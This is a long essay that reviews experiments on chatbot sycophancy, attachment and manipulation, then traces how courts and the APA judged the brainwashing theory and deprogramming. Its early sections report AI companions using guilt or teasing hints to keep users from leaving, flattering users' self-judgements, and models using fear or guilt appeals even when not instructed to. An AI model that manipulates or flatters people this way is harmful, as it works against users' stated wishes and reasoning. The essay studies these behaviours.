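These results show that the models influenced how people judged themselves. It is less clear that the flattering model distorted their judgement, because nobody established who had been at fault in the 800 quarrels. The other two experiments are clearer, since they used invented dilemmas based on cases where readers had agreed that the person was wrong. None of the experiments had a neutral group, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

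A refusal to apologise may hurt someone, but the experiment measured intentions and did not track what happened to the relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study in which participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with an AI. The flattering version reliably made them feel good at the time, but it did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives, which support from other people typically does. It also changed how they approached their close relationships.

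### Attachment, and what happens at goodbye

The best-known trial of attachment to chatbots is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

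An early version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison was risky because the assigned version affected how long people used the chatbot, which was about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and just over four with text. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back differences between the groups that random assignment had evened out. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

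The trial did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how four weeks of ordinary use affects people.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and compared a single exposure with a month of use. The relationship-seeking version lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points on average. That benefit shrank with repeated use, but their attachment to the model persisted, and their longer-term wellbeing did not improve. It is concerning when people stay attached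 to a product as they enjoy it less, though the researchers did not find that the model had made anyone ill.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps, ending each chat with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or hints at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app, never did this.

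The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion bot, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
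| A plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Complaint at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer, but not always for the reason their wording suggests. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and some people wrote back because they were angry. Three quarters of the participants who sent another message after one of the tactics repeated that they were leaving. The hint held people longest and annoyed them least, so complaints would be a poor guide to which tactic works best.

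This experiment offers better evidence of illegitimate influence than the political experiments, because the user had just said what they wanted and the reply worked against it without giving a reason. The evidence is not conclusive, since a friend might also bring up one more thing when someone is leaving. The reply is much more objectionable if the chatbot has nothing to add. Even the most effective reply kept people only 82 seconds longer than a plain farewell. The experiment could not show whether the same tactic does more serious harm, such as making someone lose an hour's sleep every night.

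### A technique in the transcript and a technique that works

Margaret Singer's list of techniques could show what recruiters did, but not how well it worked. Researchers can count the techniques a chatbot uses and separately measure their effects.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran an experiment at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. Two other groups talked with a model that had a hidden goal. In one of these groups the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part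 of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, the researchers used another language model to look for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and disparaging outsiders. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version given manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the version without them, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or actions. Both did better than the cards on some measures. In the conversations about investments and in those about supplements, the manipulative version did better than the other on one measure.

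Particular techniques did not reliably help either. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

A transcript full of manipulative phrases therefore doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind, but failing to persuade doesn't make a technique acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt as a harm in itself because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning. They separately assess whether it succeeds and whether the result is bad for the person. The model with no manipulative instructions still used these techniques in about one reply in eleven, which a company would want to know even if they had persuaded nobody.

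The results also varied by topic and country. The model had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on supplements, and people in India usually responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. A finding about how manipulative a chatbot is on one topic or in one country may therefore not apply to others.

What people know beforehand also matters. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking with a persuasive model. In one experiment, another group also learned the model's goal. The warning gave some protection, but in the sycophancy experiments, learning that an AI had written the reply gave none. A similar test on the Unification Church's dinner guests would have been a good way to find out how much the recruiters' silence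 about the Church mattered, but nobody ran one.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of these conversations were short. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested whether agreeable feedback makes people overconfident, and its participants took a median of 5.4 minutes to complete the whole study. Even in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas Micky Small was spending more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT.

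The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online survey sites. Payment keeps people in political arguments they would otherwise abandon, so the experiments may overstate the effect of political chatbots. They may also understate the effect of companion bots, because someone who is paid to chat with one is less emotionally involved than someone who sought one out after a bereavement.

Ethical rules exclude the people most relevant to the most serious complaint about chatbots, that they cause delusions. No committee would let researchers flatter the delusions of someone becoming psychotic. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could not defend causing real harm, so they invented the funds and supplements. In the experiment where a model argued for conspiracy theories, the researchers had it correct its false claims afterwards. In an earlier version of the sycophancy paper, Cheng,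 Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing people. These precautions were proper, but they mean the experiments cannot show whether chatbots cause delusions.

Models also change faster than journals publish. GPT-4o was one of the 11 models in the sycophancy experiments that Science published in March 2026, but OpenAI had retired it a month earlier. A finding about one model's flattery may not apply to its successor. The findings about people should last longer, since people will presumably continue to grow more certain when someone agrees with them.

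### Months of intimate use

A critic could accept all these results but object that the experiments tested the wrong kind of exposure. Someone who talks with a chatbot every night for months may come to trust it and see less of friends who would disagree with it, and each conversation can build on the last. Edgar Schein argued that new beliefs last when someone who matters to the believer keeps confirming them, and a nine-minute experiment can't reproduce that repeated confirmation.

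Some evidence supports this reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs that Moore and colleagues had also described. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot each made the other more likely to endorse delusions fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that, in two surveys of users of Character.AI, a companion app, taken about a year apart, sustained companionship was associated with lower wellbeing and less contact with people. But neither study was a controlled experiment, and only 37 per cent of the Character.AI users answered the second survey. About a quarter of those who did had stopped using chatbots, so many users were clearly able to leave.

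Other evidence suggests that more exposure does not always mean more influence. De Freitas and colleagues found that hinting that there was more to say worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, though neither is long enough to form much of a bond. The mood benefit of relationship-seeking AI wore off over a month. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents data from four weekly conversations on the same topic, which could help show whether persuasion strengthens or weakens over time. But the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four models, so the data are better suited to comparing models than to measuring the effect of using one at all.

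A longer trial could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and randomly assign them to one of three groups for a year. The first group would keep the ordinary version. The second would get a version that disagrees more readily and does not endorse unsupported beliefs. The third would get the ordinary version with a limit on late-night use, to separate the effect of flattery from that of lost sleep. Clinicians who did not know the assignments would assess everyone's beliefs, sleep and relationships. The trial would be easier to justify than one that exposed new people to flattery, because nobody would get a riskier chatbot than the one they already used.

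The difficulty is size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that develop the problem. The table applies this to the general population's rates of psychosis. Heavy users may have higher rates, which would make the trial smaller.

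| Outcome within a year | Cautious version | Ordinary version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New psychotic disorder, risk up by a tenth | 26.6 per 100,000 | 29.3 per 100,000 | 6.2 million |
| New psychotic disorder, risk doubled | 26.6 per 100,000 | 53.2 per 100,000 | 88,000 |
| First psychotic experience, risk doubled | 2.3 per 100 | 4.6 per 100 | 1,000 |

A university could manage the last of these, even if participants dropped out as fast as the Character.AI users did and it therefore had to start with 2,700 people in each group. Only a company with many millions of users could manage the others. If the cautious version led to fewer psychotic experiences, that would be strong evidence that the ordinary version's flattery had been causing some of them. If the groups did not differ, the trial would be evidence against a doubling of risk, but it could easily miss a smaller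 increase or one confined to a few susceptible people.

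## How courts and professional bodies judged the theory

American judges in the 1980s had no experiments to help them assess the theory of coercive persuasion, so they looked to professional bodies, above all the American Psychological Association (APA). In the first half of 1987, the APA signed a legal brief against the theory, withdrew its signature, and then rejected a report supporting it. Both supporters and opponents of the theory have since misreported what these decisions meant.

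### Margaret Singer's task force

The APA's ethics board proposed a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion in July 1983. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000), published in a journal aligned with the critics, quotes the founding memorandum. The board wanted to know how such techniques worked and when people needed protection from them. It already assumed that the Unification Church and Scientology used them, although part of the task force's job was to find out whether they did.

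The APA asked Margaret Singer, the theory's best-known advocate, to chair the task force examining it. According to Introvigne's *Liar, Liar*, she recruited most of the other members, who included Michael Langone of the American Family Foundation.

Board members saw the final draft in autumn 1986. Most thought it "a good report", according to a staff memorandum that Amitrani and Di Marzio quote, but they wanted specialists to review it before they decided anything. Two outside psychologists and two board members then read it closely, and all four found serious faults.

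Jeffrey Fisher, of the University of Connecticut, sympathised with the task force because "no good, hard data exist", but he thought it had drawn conclusions anyway. The draft stated that a significant percentage of members came to harm but gave no figures. It relied on press stories, which are often about unusual cases. It attributed the same effects to some 3,000 groups without evidence that they all had them. Fisher also pointed out that the kind of dependence it described can exist between patients and their doctors.

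Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, of the University of Haifa, had no sympathy for the movements and was inclined to agree that their leaders were dishonest, but he doubted that psychology could support that judgement. On how persuasion works, he wrote, "We just don't know, and we should admit it." He also complained that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing and that the task force had never defined the techniques it was supposed to investigate.

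Catherine Grady, one of the two board members, made what may be the most damaging objection. In the passage Introvigne quotes, she said the techniques on the task force's list were indistinguishable from those of advertisers, schools, mainstream churches and Weight Watchers. More data would not have answered her objection, because researchers can't measure how often a technique overpowers people until someone has defined it.

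On 11 May 1987 the ethics board of the American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force that its report "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". It asked the members to mention the rejection if they circulated the report. It added that, after much consideration, it did not think it had "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position". The board rejected Singer's case for the theory but did not rule that the theory was false.

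### The brief that the APA signed for six weeks

The APA's lawyers had told it about David Molko and Tracy Leal's lawsuit against the Unification Church. In February 1987, three months before that memorandum, its directors voted to join the brief against Singer's testimony. Some members objected because the APA's own task force had not yet reported on the same question. The directors reconsidered and narrowly voted to withdraw.

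In its motion to the court, the American Psychological Association (APA, 1987) called its signature on the brief "premature, for organizational reasons". It stressed that it was not endorsing the opposite view and might later agree with the brief. Fowler and Bigg (1989), the APA's chief executive and a member of its legal staff, later confirmed that the reasons were procedural. After the ethics board rejected Singer's report, the APA's lawyer suggested that the association might rejoin the case, which had by then reached the US Supreme Court. The APA did not pursue this because of its budget and other business.

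Introvigne has claimed far more about these events than the documents support. In a 1997 radio programme that Amitrani and Di Marzio quote, he said that the APA had declared brainwashing "to be nonexistent". In *Liar, Liar* he made the narrower claim that the APA had twice declared the theory unscientific as applied to new religious movements, once in the brief and once by rejecting the report. But the APA had taken its name off the brief, and the board rejected only a particular report. Introvigne answers that the report stated the theory faithfully, so the board could not have rejected the report without rejecting the theory. In his view, the issue on which the board took no position was the wider one of unethical persuasion.

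Amitrani and Di Marzio reply that the board had defined the issue in 1983 as coercive techniques in religious groups and training seminars. Their reading is more natural, because both outside reviewers had complained of how little anyone knew, and a board that took them seriously had good reason to reject the report without ruling on the theory. Langone told Amitrani and Di Marzio that during a deposition he once received a photocopy of the memorandum that lacked the paragraph about insufficient information.

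The critics' accounts also contain distortions. Richard Ofshe wrote in 1989 that the brief had been "improperly slipped through" the APA's structure. Fowler and Bigg checked and found that the APA had followed its procedures and that the directors had voted. Benjamin Zablocki interpreted the APA's failure to support the brief as an implicit censure of the sympathisers, although the APA had said in its motion that it intended no such censure. Amitrani and Di Marzio play down the rejection of the report as the work of four people, but those four only reviewed the report and the board made the decision.

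An APA division for psychologists interested in religion gave a more accurate summary. After hearing from both camps in 1990, its executive committee found no consensus that enough research existed to equate religious groups' usual methods of influence with coercive persuasion. The committee invited anyone with relevant research to present it.

### Molko: a lie about who was inviting

The California Supreme Court decided Molko and Leal's case, *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, in October 1988. A lower court had ended the case before trial, and the question was whether a jury should hear it, so Justice Mosk (1988) had to take the facts in the light most favourable to Molko and Leal.

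Molko was 27 and had recently qualified as a lawyer when two strangers approached him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. They invited him to dinner with an "international community" of socially conscious people. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner they persuaded him to visit a farm at Boonville, a few hours to the north. Exercise, lectures and discussions filled the days there, and a group member went with him everywhere. On the second day he asked again about religion and got the same answer. He said he wanted to leave. His hosts told him he was free to go and a bus left at three in the morning, but they urged him to stay.

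On the twelfth day a member told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was confused and angry, but he stayed for several more weeks of training, gave the Church $6,000 and became a member. Leal, a 19-year-old student, had asked her hosts directly whether they were Moonies. They admitted it 22 days after they met her, and she stayed too. Both left the Church only after deprogrammers abducted them.

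To prove fraud in California, a claimant must show that someone knowingly lied or hid the truth, intending the claimant to rely on the deception, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered damage as a result. For the sake of argument, the Church conceded that its recruiters had knowingly lied to draw Molko and Leal in. It contested only their reliance, since both knew the truth before they joined. Molko and Leal answered that by then the Church had made them incapable of refusing. Their fraud claim therefore depended on the brainwashing theory to connect the early lie to their later decision to join.

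Mosk, writing for six of the seven judges, observed that respected authorities disagreed about whether brainwashing existed. "We need not resolve the controversy," he wrote. The disagreement meant that a jury had a question of fact to decide, and he thought Molko's and Leal's own statements were enough to raise it. He rejected the lower courts' reasons for excluding Singer's declaration, but he didn't ask whether scientists generally accepted her theory.

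The First Amendment protects religious belief absolutely but allows the state to regulate conduct. Molko and Leal said the Church had a doctrine of "Heavenly Deception" that let members lie to give people a chance to hear its teachings. The Church denied this in court. Mosk held that even a lie with a religious motive was conduct. Unlike a novice entering a monastery, Molko did not know what he was submitting to. The Church could still worship, preach and recruit openly if courts made it pay damages for deceiving people. In the earlier Katz case, a court had refused to let parents take legal charge of adult members, but here the former members were suing for themselves.

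Leal also sued for false imprisonment and lost. Nobody had restrained her or threatened her with force. She had stayed because she believed her family would be damned if she left, and the court held that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. The court allowed Molko to keep seeking the return of his $6,000 under the doctrine of undue influence, which lets courts undo gifts or contracts obtained by unfair pressure or abuse of trust.

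Mosk was less neutral about brainwashing than his disclaimer suggests. He needed a compelling public interest to justify even a small burden on religion, and he found it partly in the dangers of coercive persuasion. He thought these could include schizophrenia and suicide, citing a 1977 law review article. He also cited Lifton and Schein for the view that brainwashing is "remarkably effective", though both had found very few lasting converts.

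Justice Carl Anderson agreed about false imprisonment but would have ended the rest of the case. He thought the evidence showed two people making up their own minds. Molko had resented the lectures, threatened to hit a member who was following him, and doubted that the Church's leader was the Messiah. He had also withheld several thousand dollars from the Church, and testified, "I drew the line." Anderson argued that any damage came from the conversion, not the lie. He also thought a jury could not decide whether faith or brainwashing had produced a conversion without judging the faith, because the supposed signs of mind control, such as separation from family and an emphasis on guilt, were also common in established churches.

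Anderson's examples are good evidence against the claim that Molko had lost his will, but weaker evidence against the complaint of deception, because a man can argue, doubt and hold back his savings and still be at the farm only because someone lied to him. Molko's case is harder to make for the period after the twelfth day. He knew the truth by then, and he may have stayed because he had made friends and wanted to see where it led. To win on the majority's reasoning, he would have had to persuade a jury that he could not have left.

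### Kropinski and Fishman: keeping the experts out

Federal judges had to decide whether an expert could present the theory to a jury at all. They applied the general acceptance test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which scientific testimony is admissible only if its basis is generally accepted in its field.

In *Kropinski v. World Plan Executive Council* (1988), a man sued an organisation that he said had used transcendental meditation to brainwash him. The trial judge let Singer testify, but a federal appeals court unanimously held that this was a mistake. The court found no evidence that her theory of thought reform without physical threats had "a significant following in the scientific community, let alone general acceptance". The record was incomplete, however, so a claimant with more evidence might have hoped to do better.

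Steven Fishman did gather more evidence, but he lost. Prosecutors had charged him with eleven counts of mail fraud for dishonestly obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and argued that Scientology's influence techniques had contributed to his state of mind. Singer was going to testify that Fishman was already highly suggestible and that these techniques had led him to live in a delusion. Ofshe was going to describe a long programme of influence that had led Fishman to see nothing wrong in the fraud.

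The two sides gave Jensen about equal numbers of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, so he looked to the professional associations. The APA had rejected Singer's report. The American Sociological Association had signed a brief against the theory in 1989, but withdrew after Ofshe and other members protested and had taken neither side since. Jensen concluded that the evidence showed, at best, that the experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". Fishman lost on this point because he had the burden of showing general acceptance.

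Jensen dated the APA's rejection of the report to October 1988, about seventeen months after the date on the board's memorandum. He also left out the board's admission that it knew too little to take a position. Neither point would have changed the result, because an association with no position on a theory has not accepted it.

Jensen excluded less of Singer's testimony than many people suppose. She could testify about her examination of Fishman and his state of mind at the time of the alleged crimes, and could repeat what he had told her about Scientology if it formed part of her diagnosis. But she could not use thought reform to explain his condition. She also could not base her opinion on a loss of self-control, because Congress had limited the insanity defence in 1984 to defects of understanding. Jensen excluded all of Ofshe's testimony, and would have done so even if the theory had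 been generally accepted, partly because Ofshe was not a mental health professional.

Recent writers have attributed to Jensen's opinion a finding and a quotation that do not appear in it. Introvigne (2026), in *Global Anti-Cultism and the Return of “Brainwashing” Theories*, says the judge found that the theories relied on circular reasoning. National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), which takes the defence's side in a later case, quotes a passage about the APA's rejection of "the theories of Singer and Boulette".

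### What it means to exclude a theory

Disagreement among experts helped Molko and Leal get a trial but stopped Fishman from using the theory. The two results are compatible because Mosk was asking whether a factual question remained open, while Jensen was asking whether one answer was settled enough for an expert to present to a jury as science. A dispute between experts suggests that the question was open and that the answer wasn't settled enough for that.

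A theory can fail the general acceptance test and still be true, and many correct theories would have failed it when they were new. Jensen did not find that influence without force is always harmless, or that Scientology had left Fishman's judgement intact. But the exclusion is still some evidence against the theory. Singer had been making her case for more than a decade, and a claim as precise as hers and Ofshe's about how much pressure overcomes a person should have led to studies that impressed at least one of the two associations.

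In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in federal courts with a broader inquiry into reliability, in which general acceptance is one of several considerations. The table applies the four main considerations to the claim that a group can override its members' will without force.

| What the judge considers | How the claim does |
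|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test it, and has | Researchers can test it, and Barker's workshop figures count against the strongest version |
| Whether specialists have reviewed and published the work | Singer published articles, but no statistical breakdown of her main interviews |
| How often the method gives a wrong answer | Nobody knows |
| Whether the field accepts it | The field is divided |

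*A Critique of "Brainwashing" Evidence in Light of Daubert*, which CESNUR has put online, concludes that courts should exclude the evidence under either rule. The error rate is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers can't measure how often experts are wrong when they say a group overpowered someone, because they have no independent way to tell who was overpowered.

An expert who wanted to testify that a chatbot had taken away a user's power to choose would meet the same difficulty, though this is an inference. The controlled experiments measure average changes in opinion and behaviour, so they give no method for deciding whether a particular user could have stopped. The kind of testimony Jensen allowed Singer to give would be easier to defend. A psychiatrist could describe the user's illness and what the user said about the conversations without offering a theory that the user's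 will was overridden.

### Witnesses with something at stake

Each camp accused the other's experts of bias. Opposing lawyers argued in a *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991) that Singer's bias disqualified her as an expert. Singer and Ofshe sued the APA, the American Sociological Association and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them. A federal judge dismissed the case in 1993, holding that racketeering laws do not apply to academic disputes, and a California judge dismissed a second version in 1994.

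One of their allegations concerned money. In December 1989 three sociologists met representatives of the Unification Church in New York, and a memorandum later written by one of the sociologists shows that they discussed possible Church funding for future work. Introvigne, who recounts this in the scholars' defence, says that the three disagreed about it and that Singer never proved that any money followed.

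The worry is reasonable even if nobody falsifies anything. A movement can fund research by scholars it expects to be friendly and refuse access to others. A scholar who hopes to be invited back may leave an awkward finding out of an article. The critics' experts had a comparable interest, since their standing as witnesses depended on the theory they were asking courts to accept.

Zablocki thought that pressure of another kind had distorted the debate. In his 1997 article "The Blacklisting of a Concept", he complained that sociologists of religion had put the idea of brainwashing off limits. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* describes how he came to the theory. While living in religious communes as a researcher, he saw some members lose weight and become so withdrawn that he could not hold a conversation with them. At first he took this for a spiritual crisis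 of the kind that saints have described, but he changed his mind after reading Lifton.

Zablocki had some grounds for saying the concept had been blacklisted. Introvigne wrote at about that time that opposition to the theory was "virtually unanimous" among psychologists and sociologists of religion, though Jensen had received about as many expert statements for it as against it. Lawyers collected those statements, so they don't show that the two fields were evenly split. But "blacklisting" is too strong. Zablocki's article appeared in a scholarly journal, Singer wrote about cults for a standard medical manual, and she and Ofshe both spoke at an APA convention after the APA rejected her report. A concept can also become unpopular because the evidence for it is poor. Zablocki himself thought that Singer's task force had gone too far in asking the APA to treat brainwashing in religious groups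 as proven.

Nearly every witness in this debate has a side, so the most useful evidence is what people concede against their own interest, because readers can accept it without trusting their motives. Beit-Hallahmi disliked the movements but still advised the APA not to publish the report. Singer accepted that Barker's recruitment figures were generally right.

### The theory under other names

Introvigne argued in July 2026 that the brainwashing theory is coming back in disguise through three kinds of law. He was writing in Bitter Winter, which campaigns against the theory.

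Legislators developed the law of coercive control for abusive partners who isolate, monitor and dominate someone at home. Some British parliamentarians want to extend it to religious groups, and an inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria has heard similar proposals. Introvigne objects that a congregation lacks the mixture of intimacy, emotional dependence and shared finances found in a marriage. That is true of most congregations, but less true of a commune or of Molko's life in 1979, when he was living in a Church house and preparing for an exam course that the Church had promised to pay for.

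Introvigne's second route is "spiritual abuse", a term evangelical writers coined for bad leadership in churches and psychologists later broadened. In *Samrai v. Kalia* (2024), a case against a Hindu priest, an English judge was unimpressed by expert evidence of spiritual abuse. In Japan, according to Introvigne, the idea "played a role" in the rulings that dissolved the Unification Church. But the Tokyo District Court based its order of March 2025 on the unlawful methods the Church had used to get donations over several decades, which a court can establish without any theory of mind control.

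French lawmakers never abandoned the idea. Introvigne accurately describes France's 2024 law as criminalising "psychological subjection", but prosecutors must also show serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair judgement. In either case, they must show that the subjection gravely damaged the person's health or led to gravely harmful behaviour. The harm requirement limits the offence, but the wording on techniques is less reassuring, because French courts may have to hear the same dispute between experts that Jensen kept from his jury.

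Trafficking law is the third route, and has produced the most disputed conviction. The company OneTaste sold courses in "orgasmic meditation". In June 2025 a Brooklyn jury convicted its founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, on federal forced labour charges (Marcelo, 2025, *Leaders of ‘orgasmic meditation’ women’s wellness company OneTaste convicted*). The judge later sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half.

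*Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes much more than persuasion. By its account, the two women encouraged members to go into debt for courses, kept them under constant surveillance in shared homes, deprived them of sleep and subjected them to sexual abuse. Members then worked long hours for little or no pay. Some performed sex acts with investors and clients because they feared losing their jobs, being shunned, or facing financial and spiritual ruin. The court awarded seven victims about $888,000. Salvatore (2025), in *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case*, reports that the judge had earlier refused to overturn the verdict and called the evidence abundant.

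Introvigne calls this the first federal conviction based solely on psychological influence, which is hard to reconcile with the debts, surveillance and sleepless nights that prosecutors described. The defence has a stronger point about how the theory reached the jury. According to the National Law Review article, the nine women who testified had all left OneTaste voluntarily, and no expert testified about brainwashing. Yet a prosecutor told the jurors that "choice wasn't something they were in a psychological state to even consider". That is very close to what Singer had wanted to say in court, but because a lawyer said it in a closing speech, no judge had to assess its scientific basis.

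The jury could have convicted without believing that anyone had been brainwashed. Since 2008 the forced labour statute has covered threats of psychological, financial or reputational harm, if the harm is serious enough to make a reasonable person in the victim's circumstances keep working to avoid it. Because jurors consider how the pressure would affect a reasonable person, that standard is closer to the comparison of the beggar and the mugger than to brainwashing. Prosecutors also charged only a conspiracy, as Parlato points out in *OneTaste Case Raises Questions Over Forced-Labor Conspiracy Charge*, an article sympathetic to the two women. The jury had to find that the women had agreed to obtain forced labour, not that they had succeeded. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that any technique overpowered anyone.

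Daedone and Cherwitz have filed a notice of appeal, and both were in federal prison in September 2026. The appeal judges may have to decide whether the fear of losing a job, friends or a belief system can count as serious harm. They could do so without deciding whether brainwashing exists, a question Mosk also left open in 1988.

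## Deprogramming: what happened when people acted on the theory

Some families acted on the brainwashing theory before experts and judges had agreed about it. From 1971 they could turn to Ted Patrick, a Californian state employee with no training in psychology, who had begun removing young people from the Children of God. He called his method deprogramming, reasoning that if a group had programmed someone, another person could undo it. He wrote openly about using force in his 1976 book, *Let Our Children Go!*. He served several prison terms, but others soon took up the work.

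### How a deprogramming worked

A deprogramming usually started when a worried parent rang a helpline or a parents' organisation and a volunteer passed on a deprogrammer's name. The Cult Awareness Network, the largest American organisation on the critics' side, ran a national hotline and had volunteer "contacts" around the country. Deprogrammers charged thousands of dollars and brought helpers, often former members of the same group or a similar one.

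Some teams then seized the person in the street, but Carol Giambalvo, who worked for the network in the 1980s, said teams more often held people at home or in a cabin or motel room. She also described beatings, handcuffing and rape in a minority of cases, but still believed that deprogramming had helped to free many people.

Once the door was locked, the helpers told the member to stay and listen. For days they went through the group's doctrines, its finances and the lies its recruiters told. They also taught the member the theory that he or she had never really chosen to join, and that any wish to go back came from the programming. If the member gave in, the family might pay for a stay at a rehabilitation centre where former members worked.

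### Parents ask judges for custody

Abduction was a crime, so some parents looked for a legal way to take control of their adult children. A conservatorship gives one person control over another who can't manage alone, and California courts had used it mainly to protect people's property. In March 1977 a San Francisco judge granted the parents of five adult Unification Church members temporary conservatorships over them. The evidence he heard appears in the California Court of Appeal's decision, *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977).

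The parents described real changes. Barbara Underwood's father said his daughter had once been curious about everything but had become childlike and artificially cheerful, and that she spent many hours a day raising money for no pay. A former member testified that fundraising teams worked from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., six days a week.

The parents' psychiatrist had taken histories from the families and interviewed the members for about an hour and a quarter. He reported wide eyes, fixed smiles, a limited vocabulary and little knowledge of current events, and attributed all this to coercive persuasion. He conceded that Underwood had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist testified that the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war. She thought the only suitable treatment was the "reality therapy" at Freedom Ranch in Arizona, whose director also testified for the parents.

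All five members denied that anyone had coerced them. One, Leslie Brown, had left the group for four days to think and then gone back. A psychologist on their side gave each member three tests and found nothing wrong. The judge nevertheless ruled for the parents. "I could see the love here of a parent for his child," he explained, and he did not think he had to go beyond that.

Within weeks, three of the five had changed their minds and withdrawn from the case. The appeal court had ordered the parents not to use deprogrammers in the meantime, but the members' lawyers alleged that some parents had used them anyway. The court dropped the matter without determining whether this was true, to avoid disrupting the families again.

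The court cancelled the conservatorships of the remaining two, John Hovard and Jan Kaplan. The law had allowed conservatorships for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The judges thought this standard might make sense for property but was too vague for beliefs, since everyone meets advertisers and salesmen. They also held that the state could not force treatment on an adult believer who was not "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing or shelter, because that would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". Mosk, who later let Molko sue the Church for deceiving him, was one of two judges on the state's highest court who wanted to hear the parents' appeal.

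### Consent on the third day

Minnesota's highest court was more sympathetic to parents. Susan Jungclaus Peterson was 21 when her father picked her up from college in May 1976. He drove her to a house in Minneapolis instead of taking her home. Kathy Mills, a self-styled professional deprogrammer, was waiting there. Peterson's parents had good reason to worry. Her grades had fallen since she joined The Way, a ministry that sold taped religious courses. She had sold the car her father gave her, and she looked pale and exhausted. The ministry had published a guide that told recruiters to look for people whose resistance was low because of "loneliness, worry over exams, or other adolescent crises".

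Her father took her kicking and screaming to a basement bedroom, where she plugged her ears and pleaded with people to let her go. She testified that Mills threatened to have her committed to a state hospital. By the third day she was friendly. Over the next two weeks she went roller-skating, played softball in view of two policemen, flew to Ohio, and spoke to an FBI agent without saying she was a prisoner. Then her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, stepped outside, signalled to a passing police car and went back to The Way.

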